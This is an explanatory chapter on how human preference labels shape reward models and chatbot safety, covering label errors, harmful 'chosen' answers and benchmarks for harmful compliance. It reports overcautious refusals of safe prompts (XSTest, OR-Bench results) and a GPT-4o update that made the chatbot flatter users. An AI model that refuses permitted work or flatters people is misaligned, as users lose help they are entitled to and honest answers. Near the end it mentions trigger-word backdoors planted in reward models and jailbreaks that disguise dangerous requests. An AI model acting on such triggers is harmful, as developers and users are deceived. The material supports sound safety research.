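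Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate in practice. The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were, what the chatbot should have done, and whether it had handled the ethics of the request appropriately. Ratings of ethical appropriateness were distinct from emotional reactions such as frustration, but they still depended strongly on which type of answer the participant had just seen, even after accounting for the motive. People who had just taken the requester's side tended to find the more compliant answer more ethical too.

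Developers who want to know what people think chatbots should refuse therefore need more than a question about ethics after the vote. It would help to ask people who did not make the request, and to tell them who might suffer if the chatbot complied. Existing Chatbot Arena labels don't include judgements of this kind. A reward model trained on them will learn to score refusals low whether voters opposed the safety rule or only wanted their own request answered.

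## Errors and disagreement in harmlessness labels

A rater who votes for the more harmful of two answers may prefer it or may have made a mistake. Raters skim, misread instructions and click the wrong button, and when two answers are close, they might choose differently the next day. Developers should correct or remove mistaken labels. If the rater did prefer the harmful answer, the label is accurate, and the developer has to decide whether to reward that preference.

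Random errors can weaken a recorded preference for safer answers, but they can't reverse it as long as raters record their choice correctly more than half the time. Suppose raters prefer the safer answer in 80% of pairs but record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The safer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of recorded votes, and more errors would bring that closer to 50%. Random errors therefore can't explain why ethical refusals won only 14% of decided votes in Pasch's Chatbot Arena data. Errors would have to run in one direction to do that, as when someone swaps the columns of a file or many raters read an instruction backwards.

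Accidental labeling errors can make a preference for safety look weaker than it is. In HH-RLHF, workers chose refusals of violent or illegal requests in about 57% of comparisons. If they had recorded the wrong choice 20% of the time, their actual preference for refusals would be about 62%.

### Finding doubtful labels from score gaps

Many of the labels in HH-RLHF could be wrong, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers only about 63% of the time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for the doubtful labels without asking people to judge the pairs again.

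1. Train ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each time in a different random order.
2. For every pair, subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each model.
3. Average the ten gaps. This average is the per-pair preference strength.
4. Sort the pairs from the lowest strength to the highest.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the chosen answer lower than the rejected one, even though every model had been trained on those pairs to score it higher. Wang and colleagues give one such pair, about how to study for a test, as an example of an incorrect label. Its strength was −5.86. A pair with two nearly identical questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.0027. At the high end, with a strength of 9.16, was a pair in which a user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen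 answer refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs. The agreement rate was 0.956 for the 500 strongest pairs, 0.544 for pairs with strength near zero, and 0.164 for the 500 weakest. They acknowledge that GPT-4 isn't a perfect judge, and it may share some of the reward models' biases, such as favoring longer answers. Still, agreement as low as 0.164 is hard to explain by close calls, which would give about 0.5.

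Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining tenths produced much better models, but the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. The researchers suspect that pairs with very large gaps contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much else. A stock refusal next to detailed criminal advice could be such a pattern.

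### Repairing or removing them

The simplest way to fix a wrong label is to flip it, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one. Flipping the labels in the two weakest tenths of the data improved the reward models trained on those tenths, which suggests that many of the original labels there were wrong.

Label smoothing is more cautious. It treats each label as probably right, with a chance α of being wrong, and changes the loss to

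−[(1 − α) ln sigmoid(gap) + α ln sigmoid(−gap)].

With label smoothing at α = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is 1.39, the same as if 80% of raters had agreed, and widening the gap further raises the loss. Wang and colleagues used smoothing for pairs with negative preference strength. It also helped on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where the ordinary loss quickly fell to almost zero and the model learned surface patterns.

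Their third repair is an adaptive margin. It works like Llama 2's margin but is set to each pair's strength. A pair with a strength of 3 still has a loss of 0.69 when its gap is 3, so training keeps widening the gap. A pair with a strength of −3 has a loss of only 0.05 when its answers score equally, so a doubtful label has little influence.

Reward models trained on flipped or smoothed labels performed more steadily across the original validation set, a set labelled by GPT-4, and the pairs on which the two sets of labels agreed. The ordinary reward model did better on the original set. Wang and colleagues read this as overfitting to noise, but that conclusion depends on GPT-4 being the better judge of the disputed pairs. When GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting chatbots, all the repairs clearly helped on harmful prompts but helped less on ordinary ones, possibly because labels on harmful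 prompts contain more errors.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter preference data using only one reward model. They discard pairs whose two responses get similar scores, regardless of which response scores higher. As a check, GPT-4 judged 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Training on the filtered data led to chatbots that GPT-4 rated more highly.

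This filter removes pairs with small gaps but can keep serious labeling mistakes. For example, a pair with a gap of −5.86 stays in the data with its original label because the gap is large in magnitude.

### When the majority votes against refusals

Neither method uses any information about safety. Wang and colleagues' ten models learn from the whole dataset, and a label looks wrong when it contradicts what they learned. That works if most labels are right, but the ten models share the same data, so averaging them can't correct a bias found throughout the dataset.

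In a hypothetical set of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, each contains a refusal and an answer that complies with a dangerous request, and the refusal wins 280 times. If the reward models learn only this overall preference, they score refusals 0.94 lower. The 720 votes for compliance then have a preference strength of 0.94, and the 280 votes for refusal have a strength of −0.94. A developer who flipped the labels on the negative pairs to clean the data would reverse every vote for refusal, cutting the refusal's win rate from 28% to zero.

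Real reward models also read the prompt, but this protects the safe votes only if voters favour refusals of dangerous requests. Pasch's figures give little reason to expect that they do.

The risk is smaller in HH-RLHF, but the harmlessness pairs are a minority there too. Reward models could learn from the helpfulness pairs to score evasive answers low, and then give negative strengths to correct harmlessness labels. Scoring each collection with models trained only on that collection would avoid this.

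A negative preference strength is not necessarily an error, even when most raters favour safety. If 75% of people would choose answer A, a randomly chosen rater will pick B one time in four without making a mistake. The 25% of HH-RLHF pairs with negative strength could largely reflect this kind of disagreement. Flipping their labels helps a reward model predict the majority preference, but it also removes honest disagreement from the data.

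A more direct test for mistakes is to ask the same rater again, since raters will usually correct a slip but repeat a choice they meant. Asking many people shows whether a label reflects a minority view. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the share who prefer an answer to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 97 labels if people are evenly split and 35 if they split 90 to 10. Collecting that many labels for every pair in a dataset would be too expensive, but a developer might do it for a few dozen disputed safety pairs.

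### Chosen answers that are still harmful

A correct label can also mislead, because the "less harmful" response may still be harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 randomly selected conversations from the chosen side of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and judged whether each was acceptable on its own.

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
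- In 44.5%, the assistant did no harm only because it failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, misunderstood it or asked for more information.
- In 43.7%, the assistant was harmful, either because it answered the red-team request or because it expressed harmful opinions about a minority group.

Chehbouni and colleagues call the harmful cases an "illusion of choice" because the workers had no harmless answer to pick. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, reading each one once, so other readers might label them differently. But the labels would have to be very different for most of the chosen answers to look like good examples for a chatbot to copy.

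Automatic classifiers also detect harm in some chosen answers, but the amount depends on the classifier. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used Perspective, which mainly detects explicit toxicity, and the Beaver classifier, which also detects harms such as calm advice on unethical behaviour.

| Chosen answers in | Toxic according to Beaver | Toxic according to Perspective |
|---|---|---|
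| HH-RLHF | 33.9% | 4.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.0% | 1.6% |

PKU-SafeRLHF gives reason to distrust low figures from either tool. In the release that Duan and colleagues used, both answers were labeled unsafe in 47% of pairs, so at least 47% of the chosen answers were unsafe by the dataset's own labels. Beaver flagged only 8%. In Meta's data for Llama 2, both answers were labeled unsafe in 35% of pairs.

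In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to cut a neighbour's brake lines. The chosen and rejected answers both recommend a tool. Swapping the labels can't fix such a pair, because either order rewards an answer that helps with the crime. The pair needs a safe third answer, or it should be removed from the training data.

Duan and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with ones the chatbot generated itself, partly under instructions to avoid harm. On a scale where lower means less harmful, ordinary direct preference optimisation reached −1.02 with the human-labelled pairs and −2.97 with the replacement answers. A new training method that the researchers designed for this data reached −4.27. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the new answers, although their larger number may also have helped.

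### What models learned to refuse

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models on HH-RLHF, choosing ones without extensive prior safety training. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. Each cell below gives the refusal rate on safe prompts, then on unsafe ones.

| Model | Helpfulness pairs only | All of HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF without identity terms |
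|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1%, 0.1% | 34%, 61% | 23%, 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1%, 1.4% | 16%, 44% | 17%, 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1%, 1.0% | 26%, 63% | 21%, 59% |

After training on the harmlessness pairs, all three models learned to refuse unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. Some of these "refusals" were probably apologies for not understanding the question, since the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness pairs alone. The difference may well come from the chosen answers in which the assistant failed.

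Refusal rates also varied by identity group. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted 50 identity terms into each. On the safe versions, GPT-2 refused 92% of prompts with the term "African American" and 88% with "Hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older".

Even if workers correctly reject every racist answer, a model could learn to refuse when a prompt names a group, because words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team prompts. Words like "old" and "young" appear more often in ordinary requests for help. Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by removing every pair whose prompt contained an identity term, and refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the terms. But GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts. Adding pairs in which the chosen answer discusses these groups helpfully might work better than removing pairs.

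### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters sometimes have no settled view to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether raters have settled views before deciding how to combine their judgements. They found that one PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent in how they rate harm. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that 100 annotators rated for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

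These inconsistencies could make a dataset look more tolerant of harm than its more consistent annotators are. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings rose, so most of those changes were presumably from harmless to harmful.

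That doesn't mean 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, compared with a baseline for the same person. By this measure, an annotator who carefully separates a question about privacy law from a request to stalk someone will look less consistent than one who rates everything about privacy as very harmful. Removing the first annotator and keeping the second would raise the harm ratings, and it could teach a chatbot to refuse requests because of their topic.

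The PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts, which may be harder than choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. They found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

Repeating questions won't reveal every problem, because two raters can each be consistent and still disagree. One may always count a rude answer as harmful, while another counts only dangerous advice. A clearer definition of harm will help if they understood the task differently, but if they understood it alike and hold different values, averaging their votes hides a real disagreement.

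### A checklist for auditing safety pairs

- Confirm on dangerous prompts that the file's "chosen" column means what its documentation claims.
- Judge each answer on its own as safe, unsafe or failed. Remove pairs in which both answers are unsafe, or add a safe answer.
- Calculate per-pair preference strength separately for dangerous and ordinary prompts, and use it to decide which pairs to read first.
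- Before flipping any labels, count how many of the doubtful ones favour the safer answer. If most of them do, the method may be deleting a minority's preference for safety.
- Have several people judge a sample of the doubtful pairs again under a written definition of harm, and include some who did not write the prompts.
- Show each rater a few pairs twice, once with the answers in the opposite order, and reword a few prompts without changing the request.
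- Compare how often the chosen answer refuses harmless prompts that mention different groups.
- Keep the original labels, and test a reward model trained on each version against safety judgements that played no part in the repair.

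## What reward models learn from these labels

A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's pairs learns from the site's votes against refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs and tested it on the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). The model picked the safe answer for 8.9% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random picking. After they reversed the labels of 1,000 pairs and trained again, the figure was 46.2%.

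### Reversing 1,000 labels

Each of the benchmark's 450 safety prompts comes with one answer that declines and three that comply. The reward model scores all four and gets a point if the refusal scores highest. One prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer declines because of the risk of infection and scarring. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand and left out several kinds of request where views on how a chatbot should respond are still changing.

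A reward model that had learned nothing about refusals would score near 25%, so 8.9% means that this one consistently scored them lower than compliance. Extending the Bradley-Terry model to four answers gives a rough idea of how much lower. If g is the refusal's score minus the score of a typical complying answer, then

P(refusal scores highest) = e^g / (e^g + 3).

| Reward model | Refusal ranked first of four | Implied gap g | Implied win rate against one complying answer |
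|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, original labels | 8.9% | −1.23 | 23% |
| Random scores | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena, 1,000 labels reversed | 46.2% | 0.95 | 72% |
| Skywork's 3B model, trained on other data | 93.1% | 3.70 | 98% |

The last two columns are approximate because they assume the same gap on every prompt. They still show that 46.2% is not below chance here, although it would be on a test with two answers.

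The experiment is good evidence that the labels caused the failure, because Movva and colleagues kept the prompts, the answers and the starting model (Llama 3.2 3B) the same and changed only some of the labels. They reversed the labels on the pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest, typically a refusal next to an unsafe answer, and safety accuracy rose as they reversed more. Model size can't explain the 8.9% either, because a reward model that the developer Skywork built on a Llama model of the same size ranked the refusal first for 93.1% of the safety prompts in Malik and colleagues' tests.

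The paper's abstract gives the improvement as "+37%", which is the difference in percentage points (46.2 − 8.9 = 37.3). The score became about five times as high.

The repaired model still prefers a complying answer on more than half of the safety prompts. Its training data probably still contained most of the votes against refusals, since the refusal feature is active in 16% of the site's pairs and the two releases that Movva and colleagues used held about 240,000 votes before filtering. They also left the votes against cautious framing and for sexual content unchanged, except in pairs that were among the 1,000.

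Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which covers skills such as maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. That rules out serious damage, but a drop of two or three points in combined accuracy across those 1,415 prompts could go unnoticed, or a drop of about seven points on the 183 maths prompts.

The evidence has a bigger gap on over-refusal. The correct answer to every safety prompt is a refusal, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score 100%. The other parts mostly compare good answers with wrong or off-topic ones. Reversing the labels could therefore have taught the model to favour needless refusals without lowering any of these scores. This is a real risk because the printed examples of pairs with a strong refusal feature all involved requests for fiction. A developer who copies the method should first check that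 each prompt warrants a refusal. They should also record which labels they reverse, since those labels now reflect the developer's policy instead of a visitor's vote.

### Why a dataset's average can mislead

Training on labels that disfavour refusals does not always produce an unsafe reward model. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, the Tulu 3 mixture favours answers that violate content guidelines over refusals by 10 points. Yet when Malik and colleagues trained reward models of roughly 8 billion parameters on the same mixture, the best model from each starting point ranked the refusal first for 78% to 87% of the safety prompts. They describe the mixture's labels as judgements by GPT-4o, so its preference for compliance is weak evidence of what people prefer.

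One likely reason for the discrepancy is that a reward model scores each response in the context of its prompt, while the 10-point figure is an average over all prompts. If the labels favour compliance with borderline requests and refusal of plainly dangerous ones, a reward model can learn both preferences. The starting model also affects safety scores. With identical training data, a reward model built on a Llama model without further tuning scored 82.7% on safety, while one built on a version already tuned to follow instructions scored 89.6%.

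A negative win-rate change for refusals is therefore a reason to train a small reward model and test it, as Movva and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena, but not a substitute for that test.

### Rankings with the labels reversed

Chatbot Arena's votes also determine a public ranking of chatbots, which developers use to compare their models. Movva and colleagues recalculated the Elo scores with the same 1,000 labels reversed. The scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

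A model with a 50-point Elo lead wins about 57% of votes, and one with a 112-point lead wins about 66%. To go from winning half its votes to winning 66%, a model would need about 16 reversals for every 100 votes, so the reversed pairs must have been concentrated on certain models. Newer models with high original scores tended to lose the most, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that these models refuse less often.

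The recalculated table shows how much these votes matter, but it would be a poor official ranking. The cut-off of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a different one would change the scores. The table also counts every selected refusal as the better answer, so a chatbot could score higher by needlessly refusing to write a harmless story. Publishing the original ranking next to a separate safety score would show readers both what visitors liked and how the chatbots handled dangerous requests.

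### Training on one goal alone

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models can also fail in the opposite direction. They built eleven training sets of equal size from HH-RLHF, ranging from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, and trained reward models of several sizes on each. The models trained only on helpfulness data judged harm very badly, while those trained only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on helpfulness.

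The two failures probably have the same explanation. A reward model trained on only one kind of prompt can learn a single rule, for or against compliance, and nothing in its training limits that rule to those prompts.

Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem, particularly for large models. Bai and colleagues suspect that these models classify a request as reasonable or not, then score the answer accordingly. Larger models were also less sensitive to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training. When the researchers raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

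The tuned chatbots followed the same pattern. Red-teamers got harmful answers far more easily from chatbots tuned only for helpfulness, while those tuned for both helpfulness and harmlessness were very helpful and much less harmful.

Training on a mixed dataset did not guarantee a balanced chatbot. To explain why some early policies recommended therapy so readily, Bai and colleagues tracked reward separately for red-team and ordinary prompts during tuning. The policy's scores rose to the top of the range found in the human comparison data on red-team prompts but stayed well within that range on ordinary ones, so the policy could still become more helpful.

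The researchers partly fixed this imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during tuning. The balance of prompts therefore matters both when the reward model learns from the labels and when the policy learns from the reward model, so a developer who corrects only the labels may still get an evasive chatbot.

### What a reward model gains from HH-RLHF

Training on HH-RLHF can turn a reward model that penalises harmlessness into one that rewards it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two public 435-million-parameter reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets about summarising, answering questions from the web and following instructions, and the other was trained on those three and HH-RLHF.

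GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and refusal. Revel and colleagues then fitted

score = prompt effect + Σ (β × feature) + error,

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 otherwise. The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two texts in a pair share, so each β shows how much a feature raises the score of one text relative to the other, with the remaining features held constant.

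For harmlessness, β was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. Read as Bradley-Terry scores, these values imply that a harmless text would beat an otherwise similar harmful one about 30% of the time under the first model and about 89% under the second. Eloquence became less important, with its β falling from 1.40 to 0.81. The earlier datasets did not focus on harm in particular, so the first model's negative β supports the view that training for general quality can lead a reward model to score harmful answers higher.

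The second model still disagreed with many of the labels it had learned from. It scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs. The figures that Revel and colleagues report allow a fuller breakdown:

| Order of the two scores before and after HH-RLHF | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the human label both times | 48% |
| Wrong before, right after | about 26% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% |
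| Wrong both times | about 18% |

For 8% of pairs, training on human labels changed the model's ranking from matching the rater's label to contradicting it. This can happen because the model learns general patterns. If most raters favour a polite refusal, the model may rank the refusal higher even in a pair where the rater preferred a blunt answer.

Many of the 26% are probably doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward models got right both times, but in only 34% of those they got wrong both times. Wang and colleagues' reward models also gave a negative preference strength to a similar share of HH-RLHF training pairs, 25%. Neither comparison proves that the human raters were mistaken, since language models may share a bias that people lack.

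The 26% covers helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together, so it doesn't show how often the model fails on safety. To learn that, a developer would need the same breakdown for red-team pairs alone. The large β of 2.09 describes an average over the features that GPT-4 Turbo marked, so the model could still make serious mistakes on particular requests.

### Safety preferences that change with the wording

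A reward model can rank two answers correctly and then reverse them when someone rewrites both without changing what they advise. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this failure formally. Let A be the answer that people prefer to B, and let A′ and B′ be rewritten versions that people would rank the same way. The reward model is unstable on this pair if

r(A) > r(B) but r(A′) < r(B′).

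One example uses the HH-RLHF conversation with the user who feels better when drunk. The reward model correctly scored the original answer suggesting deep breaths or mindfulness above the other answer. The rewritten version of the mindfulness answer calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding" but still recommends breathing exercises. The reward model scored this version below the other answer, which still expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking.

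The researchers found this wording by calculating which words most influenced each score, having GPT-4o replace them with close equivalents, and repeating the process until the preference reversed. This shows that such rewordings exist, but not how often ordinary variation in language would have the same effect. It still matters for tuning because reinforcement learning also searches for text that scores highly. A policy could learn to favour phrases that raise the score of a harmful answer without making it safer.

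A second test added a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe. Some preferences reversed. These edits less clearly preserve meaning, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less after such a warning. But the reversals reveal a shortcut that matters for safety, because a reward model that gives credit for the word "safe" could reward a dangerous answer that claims to be safe.

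The third test involved sabotage. If someone has tampered with the training data, a single trigger word in the prompt can reverse the reward model's preferences. A developer who downloads a reward model from a public site may have no way to know the trigger exists. The researchers propose detecting and correcting all three problems without retraining the reward model, by looking for unusual activity inside it.

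Reward models' preferences on safety questions often seem to be fragile. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for checking whether reward models keep their preferences when inputs vary, found high risks in nearly all the models it tested on safety. The safety prompts in *RewardBench 2* exposed far more of these problems than those in another benchmark, RM-Bench, so a reward model may look stable on one set of safety prompts and unstable on another. A stricter measure than a single accuracy figure would be to test several natural rewordings of each answer and count a prompt as passed only if the safer answer wins every time.

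### From the reward model to the chatbot

Flawed labels matter most if their effects reach the chatbot. Malik and colleagues tested this by tuning the same chatbot with 17 reward models and measuring its average score on nine tasks. Before tuning, the chatbot scored 54.1. Three of the reward models were controls, made deliberately bad by reversing preferences in their training data.

| Reward models used for tuning | Their score on RewardBench 2 | Chatbot's average after tuning |
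|---|---|---|
| Nine sound models, well matched to the chatbot | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Deliberately bad model, least affected | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| Deliberately bad model, badly affected | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| Deliberately bad model, worst affected | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Five sound models, poorly matched to the chatbot | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The worst reward model made the chatbot much worse than it was before tuning. But among the nine sound, well-matched reward models, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different base model or were trained on different prompts.

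These averages don't show how the chatbot's refusals changed, and they aren't evidence about Chatbot Arena in particular. Movva and colleagues tested only reward models, although they cite earlier work in which tuning on Chatbot Arena data made chatbots less safe. Given Malik and colleagues' results, a developer has to test the tuned chatbot even when the reward model scores well on safety.

OpenAI has described a case, unrelated to refusals, in which user feedback contributed to sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, in a released product. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up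 and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An added signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, while user ratings score it 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.25 points lower. With equal weights it is 0.25 points higher, so tuning pushes the chatbot towards flattery. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its own.

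The same could happen to refusals if a developer added Chatbot Arena votes to a reward that had previously worked well on dangerous requests. General tests may miss such a change, as OpenAI's did. Its standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked positive, but its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

### Testing for harmful compliance and over-refusal

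A safety test needs both dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Otherwise, a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing everything or by answering everything.

A developer can apply this test to the reward model before tuning begins by writing or collecting a refusal and a full answer for each prompt and comparing their scores. Together, the results suggest what went wrong.

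| On dangerous prompts | On harmless prompts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal scores higher | Answer scores higher | The model distinguishes the two, at least on these prompts |
| Answer scores higher | Answer scores higher | It rewards compliance whatever the request |
| Refusal scores higher | Refusal scores higher | It rewards refusal whatever the request |
| Answer scores higher | Refusal scores higher | The labels or the test files may be the wrong way round |

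The safety section of the first *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous content and whether it avoids favouring refusals of harmless prompts with similar trigger words. Anyone repeating Movva and colleagues' experiment could usefully run it alongside the newer benchmark.

It also helps to include a third answer that declines the dangerous part of a request and offers safe help with the rest. If a bare refusal scores higher than this answer, the reward model has learned to score refusal above safe help. If a harmful answer with a few warnings scores higher, the model may be rewarding cautious language rather than harm reduction.

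After tuning, the chatbot needs its own test, because it can write answers unlike any that the reward model has seen. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A chatbot that reacts mainly to the word "kill" will treat both alike. The unsafe prompts are meant to expose chatbots that comply with everything, but *XSTest* warns that they are not a full evaluation of safety.

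Subtracting a chatbot's refusal rate on safe prompts from its rate on unsafe ones measures how well it tells them apart. The difference is 100 points if it refuses every unsafe prompt and no safe ones, and zero if it refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random. In Chehbouni and colleagues' XSTest results, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones after training on all of HH-RLHF, a difference of 27 points. Training without the pairs that contain identity terms lowered the rates to 49% and 23%, but the difference barely changed, at 26 points, so the model refused less without getting better at deciding when to refuse. For Pythia the difference fell from 28 points to 22, and for OPT it rose from 37 to 38.

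This figure should accompany the two refusal rates, not replace them. A chatbot that refuses 95% of unsafe prompts and 45% of safe ones has the same difference as one that refuses 55% and 5%, but the first would frustrate many more users and the second would help with many more dangerous requests.

Harmless prompts also vary in how harmless they look. *OR-Bench* (2024), which generates test prompts automatically to cover many more cases, defines over-refusal as declining when a safe and plausible answer is possible. This includes refusing an obviously safe question about Harry Potter's criminal history. It also includes refusing a shop owner who asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for, though a thief could send the same question word for word. Reasonable developers may draw the line differently on the second kind, so it makes sense to report borderline prompts separately and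 state the policy used to judge them.

In specialised fields, a general test can miss both kinds of error. *BioTIER* (2026) covers biological risks with 542 prompts, some that chatbots should refuse and others that they should answer. A developer could also write each request at several levels of risk, keeping the topic and phrasing as similar as possible. The chatbot is responding to the danger if refusals rise with the risk, and probably to the topic if they stay constant.

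Recording only "refused" or "complied" would hide answers that begin with a warning and then give the dangerous details, and answers that decline but offer safe help. Separate categories for these would show whether tuning has reduced harm or only changed how the chatbot introduces a harmful answer.

Results can also go out of date when a company changes its model or the filters around it. *BioTIER* tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with identical prompts and grading, to measure how much their behaviour had changed. A developer who adds new preference data can do the same by running both halves of the test before and after each update.

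## Separating harmlessness from helpfulness in labels and rewards

Developers can ask raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately rather than in a single vote, train a model on each set of judgements, and then choose how to combine the two scores. If they pool the data instead, the balance between the goals depends on how many pairs each dataset contributes.

### How pooled datasets average out

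Suppose refusals win 80% of their comparisons with complying answers in one dataset and 28% in another, on similar prompts. A reward model trained on only the first dataset would learn to score refusals 1.39 higher than complying answers, and one trained on only the second would learn to score them 0.94 lower. A single reward model trained on both datasets fits the pooled win rate, so its score gap is close to the weighted average of those two gaps.

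| Share of pairs from the first dataset | Pooled win rate of refusals | Learned gap | Weighted average of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 41% | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The raters are the same in both rows, but the resulting chatbots would behave very differently. With β at 0.1, fully optimising a policy on the first mixture would multiply its original odds of refusing by about 5, while the second mixture would divide them by about 38. The learned preference changes sign when the first dataset supplies about 42% of the pairs.

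These shares count only pairs in which exactly one answer refuses. If such pairs made up 9% of the first dataset and 16% of the second, as the refusal features do in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, two datasets of equal size would contribute 36% and 64% of these pairs, and the gap would be −0.13.

A reward model can avoid this averaging if the prompt shows which goal applies, and the larger models that Bai and colleagues trained on mixed data seem to have done so. This works less well for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training), because many present a dangerous request as an ordinary task, such as writing an encyclopaedia article.

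### What a reward model learns when raters judge by different goals

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In pooled HH-RLHF data, the hidden context is whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harm. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

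This rule can produce odd results. For example, a dangerous request might get three answers: full instructions, a refusal, and gibberish. Suppose 60% of raters judge helpfulness and rank the answers in that order, while the other 40% judge harm and rank the refusal first, the gibberish second and the instructions last.

| Answer | Preferred to the instructions | Preferred to the refusal | Preferred to the gibberish | Average |
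|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gibberish | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The refusal scores highest even though most raters prefer the instructions. If the developer removes the gibberish from the data, the instructions score highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If the helpfulness raters falsely claimed to prefer gibberish to the refusal, the refusal's average would fall to 40% and the instructions would score highest.

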